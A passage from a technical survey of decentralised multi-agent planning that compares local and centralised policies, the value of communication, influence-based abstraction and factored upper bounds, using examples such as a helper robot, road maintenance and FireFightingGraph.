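Free communication lies between the two optima. If agents tell each other everything they observe, immediately and at no cost, the team has one shared history and the model becomes a multi-agent POMDP. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove an ordering that also includes messages arriving one step late:

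$$V_{\text{no messages}}\le V_{\text{one step late}}\le V_{\text{immediate}}\le V_{\text{full state}}.$$

The four cases differ in how much the team knows when it chooses its actions. With the full state, it can pick the best joint action for each state, and its expected reward is the average of those maxima. With shared observations, it must pick one joint action for all the states consistent with what the team has observed. Without messages, each agent must pick one action for everything its teammates might have seen. Choosing with less information can reduce the team's best expected reward but cannot increase it, because the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima.

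In a Dec-MDP the agents' observations together reveal the state, so immediate communication achieves the centralised optimum. In other Dec-POMDPs it may fall short. Suppose agents 1 and 3 in the helper example each need help with probability ½, but sense their own need correctly only 80% of the time. A helper that hears both reports succeeds with probability 0.8 if at least one agent reports needing help and 0.2 if neither does, or 0.65 on average. It would average 0.5 without messages and 0.75 with the full state. Messages therefore recover 0.15 of the missing 0.25, and only better sensors can recover the rest.

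### The gap in the helper example

With perfect sensors, the centralised optimum is the probability that at least one agent needs help, $p+q-pq$. The helper that sees nothing earns $\max(p,q)$. Since $p+q$ is the larger probability plus the smaller, and $pq$ is their product,

$$(p+q-pq)-\max(p,q)=\min(p,q)\,\big(1-\max(p,q)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the agent the blind helper favours is fine while the other one needs help. Seeing the state changes the outcome only in that case. At $p=q=\tfrac12$ the optimal value is 0.75 with the state and 0.5 without it, so the team loses a third of the achievable value. At $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ the two values are 0.91 and 0.90.

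The gap is zero only if one agent never needs help or one always does. In both cases a single action is optimal in every joint state that can occur. More generally, a team loses nothing exactly when some joint local policy chooses optimally in every situation the team reaches. This can happen even in a heavily coupled team if the agents know the starting state and nothing random happens afterwards, because each agent can then work out where its teammates will be and follow its part of the best plan using only the time step. Acting on local information lowers the team's value only when random events produce information that an agent could have used but did not receive.

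If agent 1's and agent 3's needs are correlated, the gap is the probability that only agent 1 needs help or the probability that only agent 3 does, whichever is smaller. The gap is zero if they always need help together. If exactly one of them needs help every time, and each is equally likely to be the one, the gap is one half.

There is no general limit on the percentage a team can lose by acting on local information. Suppose one helper looks after 100 agents, each of which needs help with probability 0.01. A helper that sees all the agents earns 0.63 on average, because that is the probability that at least one of them needs help. A helper that sees none of them earns 0.01 on average, a loss of 98%.

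How much the team loses is also separate from whether $V^*$ factors. The four-term test on $\max(s_1,s_3)$ gives −1 for all $p$ and $q$, so $V^*$ is equally far from additive whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.25. A team can also lose value when $V^*$ does factor. Suppose that under local observation agent 1 sees a coin and agent 2 does not, and the team earns 1 if agent 2 names the side that is up. With full observation the value is 1 in every state, a constant that factors trivially, but with local policies and a fair coin it is ½.

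### What a message is worth

A policy can be optimal given what an agent observes but suboptimal compared with one that uses the full state. A helper that sees neither agent's need does best by always going to the agent that is needier on average, but a helper that sees both needs could do better. The difference in value is an avoidable loss if the agents could have observed the full state. Otherwise, it is the most the team could gain by sharing what its members know.

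In the helper example, one yes-or-no message recovers everything the team loses by acting on local information. Agent 1 reports whether it needs help, and the helper goes to agent 1 if the answer is yes and to agent 3 if it is no. If agent 1 always sends the message, it is worth sending when its cost $c$ is below $\min(p,q)(1-\max(p,q))$. The team can do better by agreeing that silence means "no" and having the agent that needs help less often report. If that is agent 3, the team incurs the cost only with probability $q$ and has an expected gain of $q(1-p)$, so messages are worthwhile whenever $c<1-p$. For $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, this raises the highest acceptable cost of a message from 0.01 to 0.1.

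Goldman and Zilberstein include the cost of communication in their model, since a message may use up bandwidth, reveal something to a competitor or take effort to compute. They show that when agents can communicate directly, exchanging their own observations is enough for optimal control, so there is no need to search for a better language. But allowing communication does not lower the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they consider.

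Deciding when to communicate is harder. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) addresses the problem that constant reporting to a central controller can saturate a network. Its algorithms compute in advance how each agent should act locally between exchanges, but they don't guarantee that the whole plan is optimal. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025), agents decide during execution whether to communicate. An agent does not know what its teammates have observed since they last communicated, so the performance it is giving up is a random quantity from its point of view. If its distribution is wide or has several peaks, the agent may have much to gain from asking.

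One can also bound the loss from below by counting bits. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) defines an agent's coordination information gap as

$$I_i=H(a_i^*\mid o_i)-H(a_i^*\mid s),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the uncertainty about the agent's best action $a_i^*$ given its own observation, minus whatever uncertainty would remain given the full state. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, turns this into a minimum probability of choosing the wrong action, and multiplying by the cost of a mistake gives a minimum loss. For the hidden coin, $I_2$ is one bit, so agent 2 must be wrong at least half the time, and each mistake costs 1. The resulting bound of ½ is exactly the true gap. The method is less informative for the helper, because a "wrong" choice costs nothing when both agents need help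 or neither does.

### Road maintenance with and without full observation

Scharpff and colleagues measured the gap on their road maintenance problem, using instances with two contractors and two jobs each. They randomised the details of 3,000 instances, 1,000 each for planning horizons of three, four and five steps. They designed another 1,000 so that an overrun would always cause extra traffic disruption unless the contractors coordinated once the delay became known, one step after the job began. For each instance, they computed the centralised optimum with their own algorithm, CoRe, and the decentralised optimum with an exact Dec-MDP solver, so the comparison contains no learning error.

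The best policy using local information did as well as the best policy using the full state in about half of the random instances. In the set built for coordination, local policies lost about 33% on average and up to 75%.

A simplified version of the problem suggests why ties are so common. Suppose that the first contractor's job overruns with probability $d$. The second contractor can postpone its own job at a cost $w$, or go ahead and risk a fine $F$ if the closures overlap. If it can see the overrun, it postpones only when necessary, at an expected cost of $dw$. Otherwise it has to choose between always postponing, which costs $w$, and always going ahead, which costs $dF$ on average. If $F$ is greater than $w$, the gap is

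$$\min\big(w(1-d),\;d(F-w)\big).$$

The loss from acting on local information is zero if overruns never happen or always happen. It is also zero if the fine is no larger than the cost of postponing, because nobody would postpone even with full information. A random problem generator will often produce jobs that never clash or fines too small to change a decision.

The experiment proves that large losses are possible in very small teams, but it does not measure how common they are among real maintenance contracts. The 33% figure comes from problems built to penalise a lack of coordination, and the share of ties depends on how the random generator sets fines and delays. Using a thousand instances makes both figures precise for these generators, but no more representative of other problems. It is also unclear what would happen with more contractors or longer horizons. More jobs create more occasions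 for useful news, but in some large populations each agent's surroundings become nearly predictable, as in the restless bandits discussed earlier.

The percentage loss also depends on the choice of zero point. If the helper's team received an extra fee of 1 whatever it did, its decisions would not change, but the loss at $p=q=\tfrac12$ would fall from 33% to 14%.

The test was sufficient for Scharpff and his co-authors' purpose. Their contractors take part in a mechanism, a set of rules designed for self-interested participants, and the mechanism requires optimal plans. Scharpff and his co-authors concluded that decentralised policies were inadequate and used only centralised methods in their remaining experiments. That conclusion assumes that the contractors can learn of each other's delays, which is plausible for a closed road but not for a rover on the far side of a hill.

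### Seeing teammates only where it matters

Agents in many teams need some information about each other, but not full observation. *Decentralized MDPs with Sparse Interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011) separates the situations in which agents must coordinate from those in which each can act alone. For example, two robots in a building may need to know about each other only near a narrow doorway.

Information that arrives at the moment of interaction may come too late, however. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* therefore lets agents communicate at a distance $\mathcal V$ that is greater than the distance $\mathcal R$ at which they affect each other's rewards. Agents in contact form a group, and messages can pass along a chain of intermediaries. Since no agent moves more than one unit per step, agents in different groups cannot affect each other's rewards for the next

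$$c=\left\lfloor\frac{\mathcal V-\mathcal R}{2}\right\rfloor$$

steps. A group can plan that far ahead as if nobody else existed, and anything it overlooks is discounted by at least $\gamma^{c+1}$. If it takes the first action of such a plan and then plans again at every step, the loss compared with full observation is at most $2\gamma^{c+1}\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tilde r$ is the size of the largest reward the team can receive in one step. The paper also constructs teams in which every policy that uses only information from within the group loses at least $\tfrac12\gamma^{c+2}\tilde r/(1-\gamma)$.

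With $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=5$, the upper bound on the loss is $10.6\,\tilde r$, which offers little assurance because no policy can earn more than $10\,\tilde r$ in total. In the worst case, the team loses at least $2.4\,\tilde r$ however well it plans. With $c=40$, the upper bound is $0.27\,\tilde r$ and the worst-case loss is at least $0.06\,\tilde r$. The theory is therefore reassuring for a designer who can choose how far the agents see, but much less so for one limited to short-range sensors.

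*Thinking Beyond Visibility* (DeWeese and Qu, 2025) studies agents with short-range sensors. In simulations, the earlier policies often got stuck because agents forgot each other as soon as they were out of sight. An agent might turn away to avoid a collision, lose sight of the other agent, plan as if it had gone, and turn back. The new policies estimate the positions of agents out of sight, either from past observations or by placing them at random. Estimates from past observations can replace direct observation to the extent that teammates move predictably. The worst-case guarantee is no better than before, but under certain conditions one of the new policies performs exactly as well as the best full-state policy, even with a small field of view.

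### Losses that come from learning

Most recent measurements of the gap use policies learned by trial and error. A learned policy may be poor because the agents lacked information or because they failed to find a good policy, so comparing it with the centralised optimum combines the two losses.

*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) contains an example in which the whole loss comes from learning. Two agents choose between actions $a$ and $b$ in a problem with only one state, which both of them see. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their average reward is

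$$J(p,q)=1-p-q+3pq.$$

Suppose two agents each choose $a$ or $b$ and share a reward of 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if their choices differ. When the second agent's probability $q$ of choosing $a$ is below ⅓, the first agent lowers the expected reward by choosing $a$ more often, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Agents that start near $b$ and improve their policies separately therefore end up both choosing $b$, which earns half the optimal reward, even though they have nothing left to observe.

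Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, ran a larger comparison. Four agents each inspect and repair one deteriorating component, and the system works if at least $k$ of the four components do. The baseline is a near-optimal plan from the SARSOP solver. This plan uses the agents' pooled information but not the true damage, so the comparison is with free communication, not full observation. The decentralised algorithms cost on average 0.3% more than the baseline when all four components had to work, and 10.3% more when one was enough.

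The helper example suggests a reason for this pattern. If every component is essential, each agent has to repair its own whatever the others are doing. If one is enough, whether a repair is worthwhile depends on the condition of the others. But the results for the system that needs only one working component show that missing information cannot account for the full 10.3%:

| Policy (best of ten training runs where learned) | Information used when acting | Expected cost | Above SARSOP |
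|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | pooled | 50.41 | – |
| DDQN, one learner that chooses the joint action | pooled | 50.81 | 0.8% |
| DCMAC, separate action choices | pooled | 53.83 | 6.8% |
| IACC-PS, best of the local policies | own component | 53.58 | 6.3% |
| IAC-PS, trained without central information | own component | 57.90 | 14.9% |

DCMAC has all the pooled information and still loses slightly more than the best local policy. The costs that Bhustali and colleagues list also imply that the 10.3% average includes DCMAC. Since the best possible local policy costs no more than the best one found, missing information accounts for at most 6.3% relative to this baseline, and perhaps for much less. (The baseline is not exact either: SARSOP places the optimal cost between about 43.7 and 51.8.)

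Under the best local policy, agents also coordinate without messages. Agents 3 and 4, whose components are expensive to maintain, never act. Agents 1 and 2 each repair their own component every five steps, with their repairs offset by three steps. Neither inspects its component, so neither gets new information about the damage. Each agent's estimate of the damage therefore follows a fixed cycle, which the agent uses to time its repairs.

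*DISPATCH* (2025) studies how to assign tasks to agents with a partial view. A learned policy fell short of the centralised optimum by 0.08 with three agents and by 9.88 with fifteen, or about 0.03 and 0.66 per agent. With seven agents, however, the learned policy fell short by 3.99 and a simpler online assignment method by only 0.97. If both methods had the same information, at least three quarters of the learned policy's shortfall with seven agents was avoidable.

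Comparing optimal policies, as the road maintenance experiment did, avoids this confusion. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) compares them on four standard Dec-POMDP problems and a new one about medical evacuation at sea. It also includes an intermediate case in which only part of the team acts on shared information. In one comparison, the intermediate policy achieved about 96% of the centralised value.

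## Factored bounds for decentralised problems that do not factor

Local policies guarantee a factored value only if the agents also do not affect one another's states. When agents work on a shared environment, one agent's decision can affect another's reward through a chain of physical effects, regardless of what the agents observe. The team's value is then no longer a sum of terms for small groups of agents, but a planner can still bound it from above by such a sum.

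### Fire spreads along the row

FireFightingGraph, a standard test problem, has a row of houses and one agent between each pair of neighbouring houses. Agent $i$ can fight fire at house $i$ or house $i+1$. Every house has a fire level, and at each step the team loses points equal to the sum of the levels. *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues, 2008) gives the rules. If nobody attends a burning house, its level rises by one with probability 0.8 if a neighbouring house is burning and 0.4 if not. A house that is not burning can catch fire only from a burning neighbour, with probability 0.8. A single agent lowers the level by one, with certainty if no neighbouring house is burning and with probability 0.6 otherwise. Two agents at the same house put the fire out. Each agent observes only whether there are flames at the house it visits, and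 that observation can be wrong.

Suppose that houses 2 and 3 are at level 1 and houses 1 and 4 are not burning. Agent 1 fights the fire at house 2, so nobody protects house 1, which catches fire with probability 0.8. If agent 2 joins agent 1 at house 2, the fire there goes out. If agent 2 goes to house 3 instead, house 2 keeps burning with probability 0.4. After a second step with house 1 still unattended, the expected level of house 1 is 1.12 if agent 2 went to house 2 and 1.31 if it went to house 3. Agent 2's choice therefore changes the team's expected loss at house 1, even though only agent 1 can act on that house. The agents have not used any observations, so this is the same transition coupling as in the ring of computers.

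The value is still a sum with one term per house, but the terms widen as we work backwards from the end. In a row with five agents, each term involves two agents at the last step, four agents one step earlier and all five agents one step before that, according to Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan (2013), in *Approximate Solutions for Factored Dec-POMDPs with Many Agents*. (The narrow terms at the end are still useful. The number of possible plans for a step grows doubly exponentially with the length of the observation histories, so the last step takes most of the computing time. In a preliminary experiment, the 2008 method ran about a hundred times faster by exploiting them.)

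With full observation, the terms widen faster. Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan note that the value function then couples all the agents after a single backup, because the planner maximises over joint actions in every state. For teams without transition independence, the two kinds of model that Scharpff and colleagues contrast therefore differ partly in how fast their terms widen.

### What a sub-problem needs to know about the rest

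Suppose a sub-problem contains houses 1 to 3 and agents 1 and 2 from a longer row. The next levels of houses 1 and 2 depend only on variables inside the sub-problem, but the next level of house 3 also depends on whether agent 3 comes to help and whether house 4 is burning. These two outside variables are the sub-problem's influence sources, and we write $u$ for their values.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling define the influence on a sub-problem as the probability distribution of $u$ at each step, given the relevant part of the sub-problem's history. The history matters because it gives evidence about what is happening outside. If house 3 keeps flaring up although agent 2 is always there, house 4 is probably burning. Once we have this distribution, we can discard the rest of the row, and the best plan for agents 1 and 2 in the small model is still their best response, in the full problem,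 to the other agents' policies. This is called influence-based abstraction.

The full problem is still hard because the number of possible histories usually grows exponentially with time, and for each one the planner has to work out what is probably happening in the rest of the row. The influence also depends on the other agents' policies, which a planner for the whole team has not chosen yet.

### Assuming the best of the neighbours

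Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki avoid computing the influence by assuming that it is always as helpful as possible. Their method has five steps:

1. Assign every reward component to exactly one group.
2. For each group, cut out a sub-problem that contains everything its rewards and its agents' observations directly depend on.
3. Work backwards from the last step, and at each backup give the influence sources whichever values help the sub-problem most.
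4. Solve each sub-problem under this assumption.
5. Add up the results.

Let $x_c$ and $a_c$ be the local state and joint action of sub-problem $c$, and $R_c$ its share of the reward. If its agents observe the local state, the backup is

$$Q_c(x_c,a_c)=\max_{u}\sum_{x_c'}\Pr(x_c'\mid x_c,a_c,u)\Big[R_c(x_c,a_c,x_c')+\max_{a_c'}Q_c(x_c',a_c')\Big].$$

Apart from the maximum over $u$, this is the Bellman equation of a small MMDP. It no longer involves histories, because the most helpful $u$ does not depend on how likely that $u$ is. The local bound $\hat V_c$ is the largest average of $Q_c$ over the starting states when the first joint action must be the same in all of them.

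A row of two agents and three houses, all at level 1, shows what this does over a single step. The best the team can do is to leave one house unattended, for an expected loss of $0.4+0.4+1.8=2.6$. Now cut the row between houses 2 and 3. In the left part, we assume that agent 2 comes to house 2 and that house 3 is not burning. Agent 1 can then stay at house 1, and the expected loss is $0.4+0.4=0.8$. In the right part, we assume that agent 2 is at house 3 and that house 2 is not burning, so the fire at house 3 goes out and the loss is 0. The bound is a loss of 0.8, less than a third of the true optimum. Agent 2 has fought two fires at once, and each side of the cut has treated the other as free of fire. (In an illustration of the method, Oliehoek and his co-authors draw the agent at the cut as a superhero.)

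In the helper example, the cut alone makes the bound too high. If $R_{12}$ and $R_{23}$ go into different sub-problems, both sub-problems contain agent 2. It helps agent 1 in one and agent 3 in the other, so the bound is $p+q$. This exceeds the decentralised optimum $\max(p,q)$ by the smaller of the two probabilities, and the centralised optimum $p+q-pq$ by $pq$. At $p=q=0.8$ the bound is 1.6, although the team can never earn more than 1. A factored bound can therefore be looser than a limit known without calculation when the cut lets a shared agent make a different decision in each sub-problem.

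### Why the sum is an upper bound

Fix any joint policy $\pi$ for the whole team, and let $V_c(\pi)$ be the expected total of the rewards assigned to $c$. Under this policy, the influence sources follow some probability distribution given the local history. An average over $u$ is at most the maximum over $u$. If $Q_c$ is at least the true value at the next step, it is therefore at least the true value at this step too. Nothing remains to be earned after the last step, so working backwards from there proves the claim for every step. Letting the agents observe the local state can only raise the result further. Hence $\hat V_c\ge V_c(\pi)$ for every $\pi$, and

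$$\sum_c\hat V_c\;\ge\;\sum_c\max_{\pi}V_c(\pi)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\sum_cV_c(\pi)\;=\;V(\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best joint local policy. The second inequality holds because the left-hand side may use a different joint policy for each sub-problem. The equality holds because every reward component belongs to exactly one of them.

The first inequality is loose when no set of policies could produce the assumed influence, such as a neighbouring house that never burns. The second is loose when the best solutions to the sub-problems require incompatible behaviour from the same agent. In the helper example, only the second is loose. Models whose value factors exactly have no influence sources, so the first kind of optimism is unnecessary.

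### What the agents inside a sub-problem observe

The proof lets the planner choose how much the agents in a sub-problem know. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki give three versions of the bound and running times for two of them.

| Version | What each agent's action may depend on | 3 agents, 5 steps | 5 agents, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO-Q-MMDP | the local state | 2.2 s | 3.3 s |
| IO-Q-MPOMDP | all observations in the sub-problem | not given | not given |
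| IO-Q-Dec-POMDP | its own observations | 995 s | 2,696 s |

For the two versions with partial observation, the planner works with vectors of values, as the solvers of Dibangoye and colleagues do, because it can no longer assign a value to each state and choose an action there. It takes the maximum over $u$ when it computes a vector from those for the next step. In all three versions, this maximum multiplies the computation needed for a backup by the number of values $u$ can take. If houses have three fire levels, a sub-problem in the middle of the row has 36 combinations of outside actions and fire levels. In FireFightingGraph one can skip the maximum, because the best influence is obviously that the neighbouring agent always comes and the house beyond never burns. The experiments involved solving ordinary small planning problems with these assumptions built in.

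The paper orders the three bounds from IO-Q-Dec-POMDP, the tightest, to IO-Q-MMDP, the loosest. This order holds for FireFightingGraph, where the same influence is best throughout, but it can fail elsewhere because the backup for shared observations chooses $u$ separately for each possible next observation. Suppose that an outside agent decides which of two states comes next, that the team earns 1 in either state, and that the observation reveals the state. IO-Q-MMDP gives the correct value of 1. IO-Q-MPOMDP makes the first state certain when it evaluates the first observation and the second state certain when it evaluates the second, for a total of 2. Both are valid upper bounds, so a planner that has computed both can keep the smaller.

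On FireFightingGraph, the two versions with partial observation were sometimes clearly tighter than IO-Q-MMDP, but they were usually close to each other. Knowing what teammates have seen apparently makes little difference over such short horizons. The assumptions about the neighbours mattered much more. An optimistic assumption at one end of a sub-problem reduced the calculated loss to less than half that of a separate row of the same size, and optimistic assumptions at both ends reduced it considerably further.

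The bound is loose because a second firefighter is so effective. In the original problem, two agents at the same house are certain to extinguish the fire completely. When Oliehoek and his co-authors tested lower probabilities, the optimistic value came closer to the ordinary one. They use "influence strength" to mean how much the variables outside a sub-problem can change what happens inside it, and how much that matters for the reward. Strong influence loosens the bound because the best case for the influence sources is then far from the typical case. Larger sub-problems are less affected, since their ends account for a smaller share of the value, but they take much longer to solve.

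### Hundreds of agents

The bound is mainly used to judge plans that come without any guarantee. For large rows, such plans came from transfer planning, a heuristic by Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan. It chooses the agents' rules one time step at a time, from first to last, and estimates the future value of each choice from small problems, such as a row with only two agents. This amounts to assuming that the value has small scopes. The method scaled to 1,000 agents, while earlier methods for general problems of this kind had handled only about 20.

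For horizons of four steps, Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki compared the estimated loss under these plans with the smallest loss that their bound allows, using the tightest bound they could find with sub-problems of two to five agents. The ratio was typically between 1.4 and 1.7 for rows of up to 700 agents and stayed roughly constant as the rows grew. The only upper bound available before assumed that no house ever burned, which gives a loss of zero and makes the ratio infinite.

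Long rows take little extra computation because the same few sub-problems repeat. All the agents follow the same rules, so the planner computes one bound for a sub-problem at the end of the row and one for each size of sub-problem in the middle, then reuses them. A network of different houses would need a separate calculation for each sub-problem, but the work would still grow only in proportion to the number of sub-problems.

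The results were better on Aloha, a problem in which neighbouring radio stations must avoid transmitting at the same time. The horizon was three steps, and sub-problems had up to six agents.

| Agents | Value of the heuristic plan | Upper bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −71.99 | −72.00 | 1.00 |
| 75 | −111.07 | −107.06 | 1.04 |
| 100 | −148.70 | −144.00 | 1.03 |
| 250 | −382.47 | −360.00 | 1.06 |

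With 50 agents, the plan appears to do slightly better than the upper bound because its value is estimated from 10,000 simulated runs, as computing it exactly would take too long. The bound is exactly −1.44 per agent with 50, 100 and 250 agents, while the plan's loss per agent rises from 1.44 to 1.53. The ratio therefore grows because the plans do worse in larger networks, not because the bound gets looser per agent.

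A ratio of 1.7 guarantees that the best joint policy loses at least 59% of what the heuristic plan loses. The plan might already be optimal and the bound loose, or the bound might be nearly exact, in which case better planning could save up to 41% of the loss. For Aloha with 250 agents, better planning could save at most 6%, so there is little reason to look for a better plan. On FireFightingGraph, the experiments with influence strength suggest that a loose bound explains a good part of the gap, but they do not prove it. Settling this would require a better plan or a tighter bound.

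The bound from IO-Q-Dec-POMDP also applies only to teams whose members act on local information, so a team with radios could exceed it. The bound can therefore help someone decide whether to buy radios, because if a simulated team that communicates earns more than the bound, no plan without communication can earn as much.

### Why a bound for a single instance is worth having

For general Dec-POMDPs, no efficient algorithm can guarantee in advance that its plan will be close to the optimum, say within 1%, on every problem. Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein showed in *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003) that finding a joint policy whose value is within a given distance $\epsilon$ of the optimum is NEXP-complete, just like finding an optimal policy.

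The argument represents a team as several provers who cannot talk to each other and who answer a verifier's random questions. Such protocols can check any statement in NEXP. The provers can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement and almost never of a false one. The team is rewarded when the verifier accepts, so the best achievable value is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Even a rough estimate of that value would therefore show whether the statement is true.

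This rules out a guarantee that covers all problems, but a particular problem can still have a good bound. Computing the influence-optimistic bound takes a manageable amount of time if the sub-problems are small, but nobody knows beforehand how tight it will be. For the Aloha network with 50 agents, it was almost exact.

An upper bound can also speed up exact planning, because a search can discard any partial plan whose bound is below the value of a plan it has already found. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki tried this with an algorithm that searches through influences instead of policies in transition-decoupled POMDPs. On one problem with a horizon of five steps and very poor sensors, a bound that took partial observation into account reduced the search from 148 nodes to 23 and the time from 1,882 to 257 seconds. On another, it reduced the nodes from 816 to 752 but raised the time from 3,924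 to 6,760 seconds, because each bound took longer to compute.

More recent bounds simplify the problem across time steps instead of dividing the team. In "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) compute bounds for long horizons. Assuming that the agents see the state at every step gives an upper bound that is too loose, while letting them pool their observations forces the planner to track exponentially many beliefs. They therefore reveal the state only periodically. The planner still has to reason about partial information between revelations, but it can disregard everything that happened before the latest one. For a lower bound, they search for good policies that depend only on each agent's last few observations. On BoxPushing, a benchmark with horizons of up to 100 steps, these policies came within 1% of the upper bound. The method does not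 split the team into sub-problems, so it does not address teams with hundreds of agents.

### Predicting the influence instead

An optimistic assumption is suitable for a bound but not for deciding what to do, because an agent that always counts on its neighbour's help will plan badly. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) studies an agent that learns to predict the influence from simulations and then plans in its own small model, while its teammates' policies stay fixed. In one example, a satellite may send a rover a route plan that makes its next move more likely to succeed. Many things may affect the satellite's decision, such as its battery, but the rover only has to predict whether a plan will arrive, and the history of earlier plans contains everything it can know about that.

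Let $I$ be the true influence, $\hat I$ the learned prediction and $d$ the relevant local history. If $h$ is the horizon and $|R|$ the largest reward in absolute value, the agent loses at most

$$2h^2|R|\;\max_{t,d}\,\big\|I^t(\cdot\mid d)-\hat I^t(\cdot\mid d)\big\|_1$$

compared with an agent that plans with the true influence. The norm adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The two factors of $h$ have the same origin as the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Chen and Peng's error bound. Since no policy can lose more than $2h|R|$, the bound is informative only if the norm stays below $1/h$. Over 50 steps, this means misplacing less than 1% of the probability after every possible history, including those that almost never occur.

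Large problems have too many histories to check this condition directly. A version of the bound that uses samples instead of the true influence still needs enough samples for every history. Congeduti and colleagues also prove a version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. Training a neural network on cross-entropy, the usual objective for predicting probabilities, reduces the average of this divergence. This helps, although a low average error does not rule out a large error after some rare history.

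In experiments on three problems (the rover, a traffic network of four intersections, and a row of three burning houses), the agent's performance improved as the prediction error fell. In the rover problem, performance was close to optimal after six rounds of training. But the experiments compared successive stages of training, and both quantities would be expected to improve with training. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a designer can use the prediction error to tell which of two fully trained models will perform better.

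The guarantee also covers a single agent's best response. If every agent in a team passes the test, none can gain much by changing its policy alone, but the team may still be far from its optimum, as with the two helpers who could improve only by switching together. The influence-optimistic bound could reveal such a shortfall, because it is an upper bound on what the agents could achieve together.

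Later work uses learned influence mainly to save simulation time. *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators* (2022) replaces most of a large network with a predictor of the influence sources, so an agent can train on a small local simulator. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) gives every agent such a simulator and trains the agents in parallel. The influence on each agent depends on the other agents' policies, so its predictions can become outdated as the others learn.

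### When distant influence fades

Transfer planning assumes that an agent's effect on a house shrinks with the number of houses between them. Several later papers have turned this assumption into checkable conditions. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (2019) uses a condition called exponential decay, under which changing the states and actions of all agents more than $k$ links away from an agent changes that agent's own expected total reward by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, for some constant $c$ and some $\rho$ below 1.

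Discounting alone guarantees a weak form of this. If effects travel at most one link per step, distant effects arrive late, when discounting has already shrunk the rewards they can change. For local policies and rewards between 0 and $\bar r$, *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) proves decay with $\rho=\gamma$ and $c=\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\bar r=1$, one must include every agent up to 43 links away to bring the error below 0.1. If the agents react to what they see up to $\kappa$ links away, effects can travel faster, and *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026) derives only the weaker rate of $\gamma^{1/(\kappa+1)}$ per link.

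Faster decay requires weak interactions. The same is true of any decay at all if the team maximises its average reward per step, as in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, because then there is no discounting to help. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* (2026) combines the two ways in which one agent's state can affect another's next state:

$$H^{\pi}=E^{s}+E^{a}\,\Pi(\pi).$$

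$E^s$ measures the direct physical effect of each state on the others, and $E^a$ measures the effect of each action. $\Pi(\pi)$ measures how strongly each agent's action responds to each state under the policy $\pi$. The first term is transition coupling, and the second contains the coupling that observation creates. If the spectral radius of $H^\pi$ (the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues) is below 1, disturbances die out over time. If each agent also affects and observes only its neighbourhood, the effect of a disturbance falls exponentially with distance.

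The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and FireFightingGraph does not meet it if we measure effects by total variation. An unattended house at fire level 2 and one at level 0 will certainly be at different levels one step later, so a house's effect on itself is already 1. Under a full-state policy, $\Pi(\pi)$ can also have entries for agents at opposite ends of the network, in which case the effect of a disturbance need not fall with distance.

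## Planning with full observation when the value does not factor

When the value function of an MMDP does not factor, a planner can either avoid representing it and work with the returns of single histories, which always split by reward component, or approximate it with an additive function. The first approach finds optimal plans but has handled only about ten agents. The second has handled thirty agents with more than $10^{28}$ joint states, though with much weaker guarantees.

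### Conditional return graphs

Scharpff and colleagues store the returns in one graph per agent, called a conditional return graph. They first assign each reward component to one agent in its scope, so that no reward counts twice. Each agent's graph has a layer for each time step, with a node for every local state the agent can reach by then. Arcs connect each node to its possible successors and carry the rewards assigned to that agent. An arc has to branch where its reward also depends on what a teammate does.

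The graph stays small because it branches only where a teammate affects the reward. In one example, agent 1 has one action and agent 2 has three, but only one of those three affects the shared reward. There are six possible joint transitions but only three different rewards. The graph keeps a branch for the action that matters and merges the other two into one. It treats the teammate's state changes in the same way. A contractor's graph therefore has no branches for a colleague's job on a distant road.

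Let $w$ be the largest number of teammates in any component. For a given move by the agent, let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the largest numbers of a teammate's actions and state changes that can affect the reward. With $|S|$ local states and $|A|$ actions per agent, the size of a graph is at most of the order of

$$h\,|A|\,|S|^2(\alpha\beta)^w.$$

For the chain of twenty agents with ten states and five actions each, this comes to 250,000 per time step even if everything a neighbour does matters. The team has about $10^{54}$ joint transitions.

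### Adding up local bounds

The graphs also supply bounds on what the team can still earn. Write $R_i$ for the rewards that agent $i$ holds. The upper bound at a node is the best total that any path from it could collect,

$$U_i(s_i)=\max\big[R_i(s_e,a_e,s_e')+U_i(s_i')\big],$$

where the maximum runs over all transitions in the graph that start from $s_i$. The lower bound uses the minimum instead. Adding the upper bounds of all the agents gives an upper bound on $V^*$, because each graph may choose its own best case. The choice covers chance events as well as actions, so a contractor's upper bound assumes that no job overruns.

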